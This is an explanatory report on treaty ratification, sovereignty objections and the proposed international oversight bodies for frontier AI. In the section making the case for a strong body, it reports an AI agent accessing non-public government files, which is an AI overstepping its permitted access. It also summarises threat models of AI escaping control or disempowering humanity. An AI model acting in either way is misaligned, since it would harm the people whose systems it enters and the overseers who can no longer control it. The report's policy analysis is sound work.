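# Ratifying treaties that create international oversight bodies for frontier AI, and the sovereignty objections to them

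## How states ratify treaties and what sovereignty objections claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies and computing sites that produce them. Several governments, lawyers and campaigners want a treaty that would place frontier AI under an international oversight body with power to set rules, gather information, inspect developers or judge whether states comply. States have created such bodies before, including for nuclear material and chemical weapons. Domestic opponents have often objected that the treaty takes away the country's sovereignty, because it transfers control over a decision, or over access to territory, people or secrets, from national institutions to an outside body.

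A state can sign a treaty and not be bound by its obligations for years, or ever. Most treaties of this kind bind a state only once it ratifies them, which means consenting to their obligations after completing its own domestic approval process. Opponents therefore have a long time to make their case, usually in a legislature.

### From negotiation to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties between states. The United States has never ratified it, but the executive branch treats most of it as customary law, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022).

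Negotiators first settle the text. States at an international conference adopt it by a two-thirds vote of those present, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. A state that is outvoted can still decline to join. States then sign the treaty. A treaty may provide that signature alone binds a state, but where it calls for ratification, signature only authenticates the text and shows a willingness to continue, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and keeps the official papers of several treaties. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

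The state then seeks domestic approval under the procedure set by its constitution. Once it has approval, the government ratifies the treaty by exchanging formal instruments with its treaty partner or, for a treaty among many states, by depositing an instrument with a designated depositary, often the United Nations. A state that did not sign can usually accede later. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The treaty enters into force under the conditions it sets, typically after a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound.

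Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. So a government that ratifies before passing implementing legislation, such as a law letting inspectors enter private premises, risks breaching the treaty from the start.

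A state can also attach statements to its consent. A reservation changes the state's obligations without changing the treaty's text. For example, when the Senate approved a treaty that restricts incendiary weapons, it reserved a right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding interprets a term, and a declaration states a policy or opinion. The Senate also imposes conditions, which require the president to do something, such as certify a fact or report to a committee. These labels are largely the Senate's own, and other governments may treat an "understanding" as a reservation if it changes the obligation in substance.

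A treaty can prohibit reservations, and a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If the treaty founds an international organisation, Article 20 also requires the organisation's competent organ to accept the reservation, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Once a state has made a reservation, other parties may rely on the same exemption in their dealings with that state.

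### The American route

In the United States, the executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, and the president then submits it to the Senate. The Committee on Foreign Relations can report it favourably, unfavourably or without recommendation, or decline to act. If the committee reports the treaty, the majority leader can bring it to the floor, where senators may propose changes to the text before they consider a "resolution of ratification". This resolution gives the Senate's advice and consent but does not itself ratify the treaty. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to support it.

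Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block a treaty if all 100 vote, and 31 can if only 90 do. Earlier votes on amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). A simple majority can therefore attach terms that keep the treaty from winning two-thirds in the final vote, or that other governments will not accept. Amendments do more damage than reservations because they change the treaty's text, and the president then has to reopen negotiations, which is rarely practical with dozens of parties.

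If the Senate consents, the president may ratify the treaty on the Senate's terms or decline to ratify it. In the oral history *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, a lawyer who drafted such terms for senators, calls the Senate's action necessary but not sufficient. The Senate also considers only those agreements that the president chooses to submit as treaties. Senators can apply informal pressure, and Rynearson recalled a committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president sent over a particular agreement. But no senator can force a submission, so a president who opposes a treaty can stop it alone.

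One example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. President Obama submitted it to the Senate on 9 December 2016, weeks before leaving office (*Message to the Senate Transmitting the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2016). In April 2019 President Trump told the Senate that joining was not in the national interest and asked for the treaty back (*Request for the Withdrawal of the Arms Trade Treaty*, Congressional Record, 2019). Lawyers called what followed "unsigning", as in the journal note *President Trump Unsigns Arms Trade Treaty After Requesting Its Return*. By then 104 states were parties to the treaty.

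The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. The National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty* page lists 1,523 treaties approved and 21 rejected up to 1999. Those totals overstate how often treaties succeed, because they leave out treaties that never came to a vote. Pending treaties carry over from one Congress to the next, though the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has to report them again each time. The first entry on a 2009 copy of the committee's list, headed *Treaties*, is a labour convention on the right to organise, dated August 1949, which had by then been pending for almost sixty years.

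Presidents have also come to use treaties less. Obama submitted 38 treaties in eight years, and the Senate approved 15 of them in that time, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. An August 2026 copy of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page listed only one for the Congress that began in January 2025, a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates. According to the Congressional Record's *Removal of Injunction of Secrecy* (2025), the Senate received that treaty on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office. If the committee's page was up to date, his second administration had submitted no treaties by August 2026.

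The government kept making commitments abroad. The State Department reported 311 international agreements and significant non-binding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, according to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026). International agreements can rest on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers, and Congress can authorise some by simple majorities in both houses.

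### Approval in other capitals

Few governments face anything like the two-thirds rule. In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons resolves against ratification, ministers can give their reasons and start another 21 days, and the Commons can object again, in theory indefinitely. But the Act guarantees neither a debate nor a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so in practice the executive decides. Parliament has more control over any legislation needed to implement the treaty. India's system is similar. Its constitution leaves treaty-making to the central government, and Parliament becomes involved when a treaty requires a change in domestic law.

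Germany, France and Japan require parliamentary approval, though a government with a working majority can normally expect to get it. Article 59 of the German Basic Law requires a federal statute for treaties that govern the country's political relations or touch on federal legislation. Article 53 of the French constitution requires a statute for several classes of treaty, including those on international organisation. If France's Constitutional Council finds that a clause conflicts with the constitution, Parliament cannot authorise ratification until the constitution has been changed. In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet, and the lower house prevails if the upper house disagrees or fails to act within 30 days.

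In the European Union, the Council, where national ministers sit, adopts the decision to conclude an agreement. The Council needs the European Parliament's consent for several kinds of agreement, including those that set up a specific institutional framework, which would cover most oversight bodies. This veto is a real constraint because no government commands a majority in that parliament as a prime minister does at home. In 2012 the parliament rejected an anti-counterfeiting agreement that the Commission had negotiated. Where a treaty also covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them normally has to ratify it as well, so a single national parliament can delay ratification.

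China's constitution gives the decision on important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but the Communist Party leadership settles the matter before the committee votes. Any domestic obstacle to ratification would therefore come from the leadership itself, and foreign governments have little public debate from which to judge its view of a treaty.

### Two meanings of sovereignty

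In law, a state exercises its sovereignty when it joins a treaty. Every state has the capacity to conclude treaties under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and no treaty binds a state without its consent. In the 1923 case of the steamship *Wimbledon*, the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to treat Germany's acceptance of limits on its control of the Kiel Canal as an abandonment of sovereignty, because the right to enter into such agreements is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

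Politicians usually use "sovereignty" to mean keeping control over decisions. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, many senators worried that the League of Nations might undermine American sovereignty. They feared what the United States could no longer decide for itself after joining, though they did not doubt its legal capacity to join. That legal capacity does not resolve the fear, because a legislature consents once, while the international body goes on making decisions for decades, and leaving may be slow or difficult. Whether the fear is justified depends on the powers the treaty gives the body, and "sovereignty" covers at least six separate complaints about those powers.

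One sovereignty objection is that an outside body would make rules for the state. This is true if the body can adopt binding rules by a vote that a member state may lose. Under treaty law, an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the clause that matters is one that makes such an exception. A body that only issues recommendations, or whose members can opt out of each new rule, has some influence over national policy but cannot dictate it.

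Objections to inspectors on home soil depend on who may enter, where, and with how much notice. Routine visits to sites a government has declared raise milder objections. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which supplements ordinary nuclear safeguards, allows snap inspections at undeclared locations, according to *US Removing Guardrails From Proposed Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a Reuters story in Newsmax. In a challenge inspection, which another state triggers at short notice because it suspects a violation, a rival government can help choose the site. The objection is much weaker where the host can refuse entry, but inspectors will also detect less under a treaty that allows refusal.

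Judging a country's nationals differs from inspection. The objection to it is fully accurate only if an international court can try individuals without their own government's consent. A power to rule on whether a state has complied is weaker, and the United States commonly enters reservations to clauses that send disputes to international tribunals. Refusing to ratify does not always protect a country's nationals, because another country can give an international court jurisdiction over crimes committed on its soil, and the court may then try foreigners for those crimes.

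In the United States, the constitutional objection has two parts: that a treaty could take power from the states, and that it could override individual rights. The first has some basis, because in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a treaty by legislating in a field that would otherwise have belonged to the states. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court left that ruling standing but read the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty narrowly, so that it did not cover a local poisoning. The second is weaker, because a treaty cannot lawfully override the Bill of Rights. However, if a treaty obliged the government to admit inspectors without a warrant, an American court might bar the search, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

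A state can lose secrets even if no inspector enters the country, because an oversight body may have the power to demand documents, samples or data. The risk grows if the body keeps what it collects or employs nationals of competing states. Treaties limit this risk in two main ways. Managed access lets a site protect secrets unrelated to the treaty while inspectors check compliance. A national security exclusion goes further and lets the state keep inspectors away from certain places or activities altogether.

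The last of the six objections is that the treaty restrains a country that obeys it but not that country's rivals. A rival may never join, in which case the treaty does not bind it under Article 34, or it may join and cheat. The objection is correct about a treaty that can enter into force without the rival, or that lacks the means to catch it cheating. Drafters can require named states to ratify before the treaty enters into force, but any of those states can then block it. Drafters can also strengthen inspection, but this strengthens some of the other objections, because inspectors with enough access to catch a cheating rival have enough to alarm legislators who object to foreign inspectors and lost secrets. Keeping inspectors out of sensitive American sites would, on reciprocal terms, keep them out of Chinese ones too.

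## The oversight bodies proposed for frontier AI and where governments stand

Governments have so far made general calls for international oversight of frontier AI, while researchers and campaigners have written most of the detailed designs. The powers a legislature would have to approve vary widely between these designs. In the mildest, an international body would advise governments or set standards. In others, it would certify states, inspect computing sites, or stop developers from training a model.

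### Advice and standards

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assembles evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every member state can discuss policy. The General Assembly created both by resolution, so no state had to ratify a treaty. Neither can require governments or companies to do anything, so there is little basis for objecting to them on sovereignty grounds.

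Heads of the leading AI companies want oversight that goes beyond advice but remains under American authority. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under US government oversight. AI companies would fund the body and at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Models from any country could later be required to pass the tests before deployment in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an international forum led by the United States, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a federal agency with power to block unsafe models.

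A body based on American law needs no treaty, so it avoids the Senate's two-thirds vote. But it gives other countries no say in the rules, and Hassabis did not explain how it would make Chinese developers submit their models. Other governments also have a recent reason to worry about depending on Washington. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

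### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. The organization would check whether a state's oversight of AI meets agreed minimum standards, and the state's own regulator would regulate the companies. Civil aviation and shipping work similarly, with national authorities applying international standards.

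Participating states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making such laws a condition of certification, so that a state that declined to act against outsiders would risk losing access to other members' markets. Each state is normally tempted to leave enforcement to others, but under this rule states would have to act together to avoid enforcing.

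The design answers several of the sovereignty objections. Foreign inspectors need not enter a company's premises, though the organisation could monitor companies for states that want the help. A country with frontier developers can set up its regulator so that the developers' secrets stay in the country. It would still lose markets if its laws didn't meet a standard the organisation accepts, which is close to having outsiders make its rules, even if its own parliament writes them. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. This keeps the most sensitive secrets out of the negotiation, but a government could then move dangerous work into a military programme.

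### A framework convention and a model based on audits

A second design separates general principles from strong powers. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed a convention in which states would agree to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. A separate protocol on public safety and security would contain the controls, which could depend on four levels of risk:

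- Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation.
- Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
- States would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

An agency would set standards and monitor implementation, under a council that takes the main political decisions.

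The convention would probably be easier to ratify than the protocol, because it would oblige states to do little. The real transfer of authority would come in the protocol, which legislators could reject. American climate policy followed this pattern. The Senate approved the framework convention of 1992, but President Clinton never sent it the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding emission limits. Countries with leading AI companies would find the joint laboratory especially hard to accept, since those companies would have to leave their most advanced work to an institution they do not control.

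In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The first argument depends on the second, because even mutually beneficial restraint is risky for a state that cannot tell whether the other is complying. National auditors would leave a state about as much control as certification does, while international auditors would need access to the companies themselves.

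### Inspections and the power to halt training

Some proposals would let an international process stop AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning systems that exceed an agreed amount of computation, then negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause AI development only if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. A legislature might find this treaty easier to approve because the pause may never happen, but it would be leaving the decision to technical experts.

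The most intrusive of these texts is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each party would have to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from developing such a system or materially advancing towards one. A new International Superintelligence Agency would implement the treaty.

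Under Article IV of the draft, training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations would need the agency's approval, and larger ones could go ahead only under special exceptions with its oversight. The agency would also monitor any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Few individuals own that much hardware, but every supercomputer exceeds it. At full rated speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily hide a very large run on unmonitored chips.

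The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each member would have one vote and no veto. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so the other members could outvote the United States on whether inspectors enter an American data centre.

The agency's Director-General could also act alone to change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, by majority vote if necessary. This power is practical because developers keep learning to do more with less computation, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. But a legislature would be approving limits that an international official could immediately tighten, so the objection to outside rule-making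 applies more closely to this proposal than to any other covered here.

Parties would also put pressure on states that stayed out, by denying them AI chips and the means to make chips. In a later version, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict training and research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the agreement recognizes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence where other methods fail. An attack on a state outside the treaty would need a justification in international law other than the treaty itself. Legislators would also have to consider that their own country might become a target if it later withdrew.

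The 2025 text is meant as an illustration, and its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. They expect that, in practice, several treaties would cover what their draft combines in one. However, they advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the danger is already out of control.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), an announcement from Stubb's office, counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories, though press reports often said 22 states. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* lists German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore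 and South Africa among those who joined. The United States and China did not sign. The United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews. *Look to the Skies*, a later essay in the UN Foundation's newsletter [Re]Group Playbook, reports that more than 30 countries had backed the call.

The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluations, and asked governments for common standards and joint reporting of serious incidents. They did not ask for a slowdown. Anews reported that they also wanted UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, facilitate verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. According to cash.ch, they asked only that members examine whether to build such a body. It might only help national regulators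 with verification, or it might send its own inspectors into companies. Leaders could sign without choosing between the two, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would ratify a treaty with inspections.

Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. Stubb said he too would prefer a similar agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's reluctance about the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, which he considers more focused, would take up the subject. Placing the body outside the UN might make it easier to defend at home, but states would still need to consent to any binding powers, most likely by treaty.

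At the General Assembly that month, Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, while the United Kingdom preferred global principles, according to *Look to the Skies*. The Council of Europe already has a convention on AI, but it creates no international inspectorate. In November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments accepted a collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December 2026 to build support before the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027.

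Talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it may be to turn such support into a treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed to adopt binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum requires every member to agree. Delegates settled for two more years of work on rules that may be optional, Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports that rich and poor countries also disagree about what makes AI dangerous.

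### Washington and Beijing

Trump dismissed the Finnish and Norwegian idea as a globalist scheme the day after its launch. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, and he has defended AI policy as a matter of national self-determination. Because this objection is to the existence of an international authority, weaker inspections or better protection for secrets would not resolve it.

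The Trump administration accepts that some AI risks are serious. In Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach described how the administration attacked foreign efforts to coordinate on matters such as bias, privacy and misinformation. It kept a narrower interest in cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), because failures there could damage national security. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

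Some members of Congress want to go further. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, has called for a treaty, and his party will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But Trump would first have to submit a treaty to the Senate, so American ratification is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

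China also did not join the September call, though it does not oppose international institutions for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share technology and coordinate policy, particularly with developing countries, and offered no founding text for states to ratify at that point. States would give up little sovereignty by joining such a body, but it would not reveal what Chinese developers were doing. Strict controls on access would also conflict with the views of some of those developers. TechCentral reported that Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology.

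Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week as the September call, and their governments then announced a dialogue on AI. The talks could lead to a treaty, but the announcement created no oversight body and gave neither legislature anything to ratify.

Other countries could begin without them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join with EU members and require safety testing and independent audits for access to their markets. This is close to the trade mechanism that Trager and colleagues designed, and each country could adopt it through domestic law. Its effect would depend on whether AI companies valued those markets enough to comply, and it could not cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

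### The case for a strong body

Supporters argue that a country cannot protect its own citizens from AI developed elsewhere. Pathogens, cyberattacks and AI systems that their developers no longer control can all cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government statistics portal, though a later review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia had lost some control over access to its own systems without joining any treaty, and an oversight body might give a country in that position more practical control over its affairs. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also question the legitimacy of a small number of people in a handful of companies making decisions that could affect everyone.

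These arguments support some form of international oversight, but not necessarily a body that can halt training. Supporters justify that power by claiming that a single failure could be irreversible. MIRI's full report argues that today's training methods do not produce AI systems that people could trust with the capacity to disempower humanity. Miotti argues in Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* that testing before release and export controls are far from sufficient, because companies are trying to build systems that could overpower national security institutions. If this is right, one undetected project anywhere could defeat the treaty's purpose, which explains why the drafters demand short-notice inspections and emergency powers. A legislator who expects AI accidents to be serious but recoverable has much less reason to grant these powers.

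Opponents doubt that states should give up the advantage AI could bring them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that the United States and China are investing in it for that reason. The larger the advantage, the more a state could gain by cheating on a treaty and the more an honest party could lose.

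Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, has a different objection. He told cash.ch that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, whereas the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws with heavy fines or prison terms for executives. That is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but national enforcement does not reach developers in a country whose government declines to act. The delay may also be hard to avoid, because rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026).

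### Whether the nuclear model fits

The comparison with nuclear inspections became prominent in spring 2023, when three OpenAI founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Critics reply that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, whereas people already use AI throughout daily life. *Look to the Skies* therefore recommends civil aviation as a model, because its common rules have adapted as aircraft advanced from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. Trager and colleagues also prefer national regulators to an agency modelled on the IAEA, partly because international inspectors could spread frontier developers' secrets.

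An article in War on the Rocks offers a more precise test, drawn from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Inspection is easier when inspectors can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones and when the technology is not deeply integrated into ordinary industry. Biotechnology does badly on both counts, because the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. The article places frontier computing between the easy and hard cases. Inspectors could find and count the thousands of advanced chips in a training cluster, but they would still need to learn what the chips are doing, and the same chips may be serving ordinary customers.

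The nuclear comparison therefore fits controls on training large models better than controls on finished ones. Chips can play something like the role of nuclear material, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, and its developer cannot recall it once it has spread. Control over training could also weaken if someone found a way to build advanced AI with far fewer specialised chips. *A Draft of a Treaty* acknowledges that states would then probably have to update the treaty, and that enforcing it might become much harder.

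## The League of Nations, the United Nations and the Bricker amendment

No government has yet put a frontier AI treaty before its legislature, so evidence of how legislators treat international bodies has to come from older treaties. In the United States, the argument over sovereignty took shape in 1919 and 1920, when the Senate refused to approve membership of the League of Nations. The League's founding document, the Covenant, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany after the First World War, so senators could not approve the peace without also deciding about the League.

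### Article X and the decision for war

The dispute centred on Article X of the Covenant. In it, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against external aggression, and the League's Council was to advise on how to fulfil that promise when aggression occurred or threatened. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, feared that the article would take vital decisions out of the control of Congress, which alone can declare war under the US Constitution. Lodge was not an isolationist; according to Teaching American History's *Opposing the League of Nations*, he wanted the United States to help contain Germany through a European balance of power, and his main demand was that Congress explicitly approve any sending of troops abroad.

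Lodge's case was weaker than it sounded, judging by the Covenant's text alone. The Council could only advise under Article X, and Article V required most of its decisions to have the agreement of every member present. The United States was to have a permanent seat, so its representative could normally have blocked advice the U.S. government disliked. President Woodrow Wilson, who had negotiated the treaty, told an audience in Colorado that anyone who thought the League would put the country at a disadvantage had not read the Covenant or was misrepresenting it.

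Senator William Borah of Idaho answered this by asking the Senate to suppose that the American representative had already joined the other Council members in deciding to send troops. Congress would then keep only "the bare technical right to refuse", Borah said, and would not dare to use it. He worried about the president's representative as well as foreign governments, because that official could commit the country and leave Congress to follow. His argument is about political pressure after ratification, so the Covenant's text does not rebut it. The objection was not confined to conservatives. Asle Gronna, whom Johnson, in *Progressivism and the Law, II*, calls perhaps the most left-wing senator of 1919, also thought the League infringed on the authority of Congress.

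Inspection played little part in the League fight. An amendment proposed in 1919, printed beside the *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge*, would have given a League commission full power to inspect members' armaments and the industries that made them. The final Covenant did not include it, so the fight is better evidence about promises to use force than about foreign inspectors.

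### The Lodge reservations and the votes

Senators fell into three camps. Most Democrats followed Wilson and wanted the treaty unchanged. Lodge's "reservationists" would accept membership on terms set by the Senate, while Borah and the other "irreconcilables" opposed it on any terms. Wilson had early warning that he needed Republican votes. In March 1919 Lodge and two colleagues drafted a resolution against the League, and 39 Republicans signed it, according to Constituting America's *Henry Cabot Lodge Senate Debate Of 1919 & The Treaty Of Versailles*. Only 33 of the Senate's 96 members were needed to defeat a treaty. Wilson had also offended the Senate by taking no senators to the peace talks.

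Lodge eventually proposed 14 reservations. Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021) sets the two most important beside the Covenant's text. The first made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations if it left the League, and let Congress give notice of withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. The second, on Article X, provided that the United States would assume no obligation to protect another country's territory, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, unless Congress decided to in that particular case. Another kept any League plan to limit armaments from binding the United States until Congress accepted it.

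The Senate rejected harsher terms. It voted 50 to 34 against requiring Congress's authorisation before the American representative could agree to any proposal that might involve US forces, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 115*. Senator Robert La Follette proposed giving notice that the United States would leave after five years unless every member renounced war, except to put down an insurrection or repel an invasion. The Senate rejected this by 58 votes to 13, according to Voteview. If most of Lodge's supporters had simply wanted to wreck the treaty, more of them should have voted for La Follette's proposal.

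Wilson said the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty". He set out on a national speaking tour to defend the treaty, but a stroke ended the tour. From his bedroom he instructed Democratic senators to hold firm against all reservations, according to Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*.

| Date | Version of the treaty | For | Against | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
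| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

These counts come from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center and Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. According to Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, the Senate held the third vote because leaders of both parties had met in January 1920 to look for a compromise. The treaty fell seven votes short in that vote.

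The March vote is good evidence that a majority of senators wanted to join the League on some terms, since 49 of the 84 voting, or 58 per cent, supported one specific version. The November votes are further evidence. Republicans mostly supported the version with reservations and Democrats the version without, so the two groups of supporters were largely different senators, and together they far outnumbered the irreconcilables.

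The vote has to be interpreted cautiously because a senator who expected Wilson to refuse the reservations could vote for them without expecting the treaty to take effect. Wilson could also have declined to ratify the treaty even if seven Democrats had changed sides and produced exactly two-thirds. A majority favoured membership, but no version of the treaty had the support of both two-thirds of the Senate and the president. The sovereignty objection explains why Lodge's supporters insisted on reservations, but not why Wilson refused them. Wilson and Lodge also detested each other.

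### The United Nations Charter

On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter of the United Nations by 89 votes to 2. The debate took six days, compared with nine months for the League, according to *On July 28* (2008). The Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) reported that the majority consisted of 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive. The Progressive was Robert M. La Follette Jr., whose father had proposed the five-year exit from the League. One of the two opponents, William Langer of North Dakota, said the Charter would mean "perpetual war".

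The UN Charter that the Senate approved gave the new body stronger formal powers than the League had. The Security Council can order sanctions or military action, and member states must carry out its decisions. But each of the five permanent members, including the United States, can veto such a decision. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, disagreement over the veto nearly broke up the San Francisco conference that wrote the Charter, and the major powers settled on a veto that could block action but not discussion.

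The United States could normally have blocked the League's Council too, so Wikipedia's *Lodge Reservations* goes too far in presenting the UN veto as the point at which Lodge's terms finally won. The Charter's veto gave more protection in one respect, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement against itself. When the League's Council reported on a dispute, the votes of the countries involved did not count towards unanimity.

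Senators also secured Congress a say over the supply of troops. Under the Charter, each member was to make a separate agreement to supply forces to the Security Council, and some senators argued that an American agreement should be a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945) reported that President Harry Truman was understood to have decided to send such agreements to both houses for a joint resolution. This gave Congress less control than Lodge's reservation, because Congress would approve the supply of forces once instead of voting on each use.

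No member ever concluded such an agreement. In 1950, after the Security Council had called on members to help South Korea, Truman sent troops there without a vote in Congress. Borah's fear therefore had some foundation, though the Council had only recommended action and an American president made the decision.

The politics of the two treaties differed as much as their texts. President Franklin Roosevelt put the influential Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg on the negotiating delegation to avoid Wilson's difficulties, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was the delegation's vice-chairman. Vandenberg worked on the provisions affecting Latin America, where he expected the Senate to insist on keeping American influence. Senators could therefore raise objections while negotiators could still change the text,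 and Vandenberg and Connally had a personal stake in defending the result.

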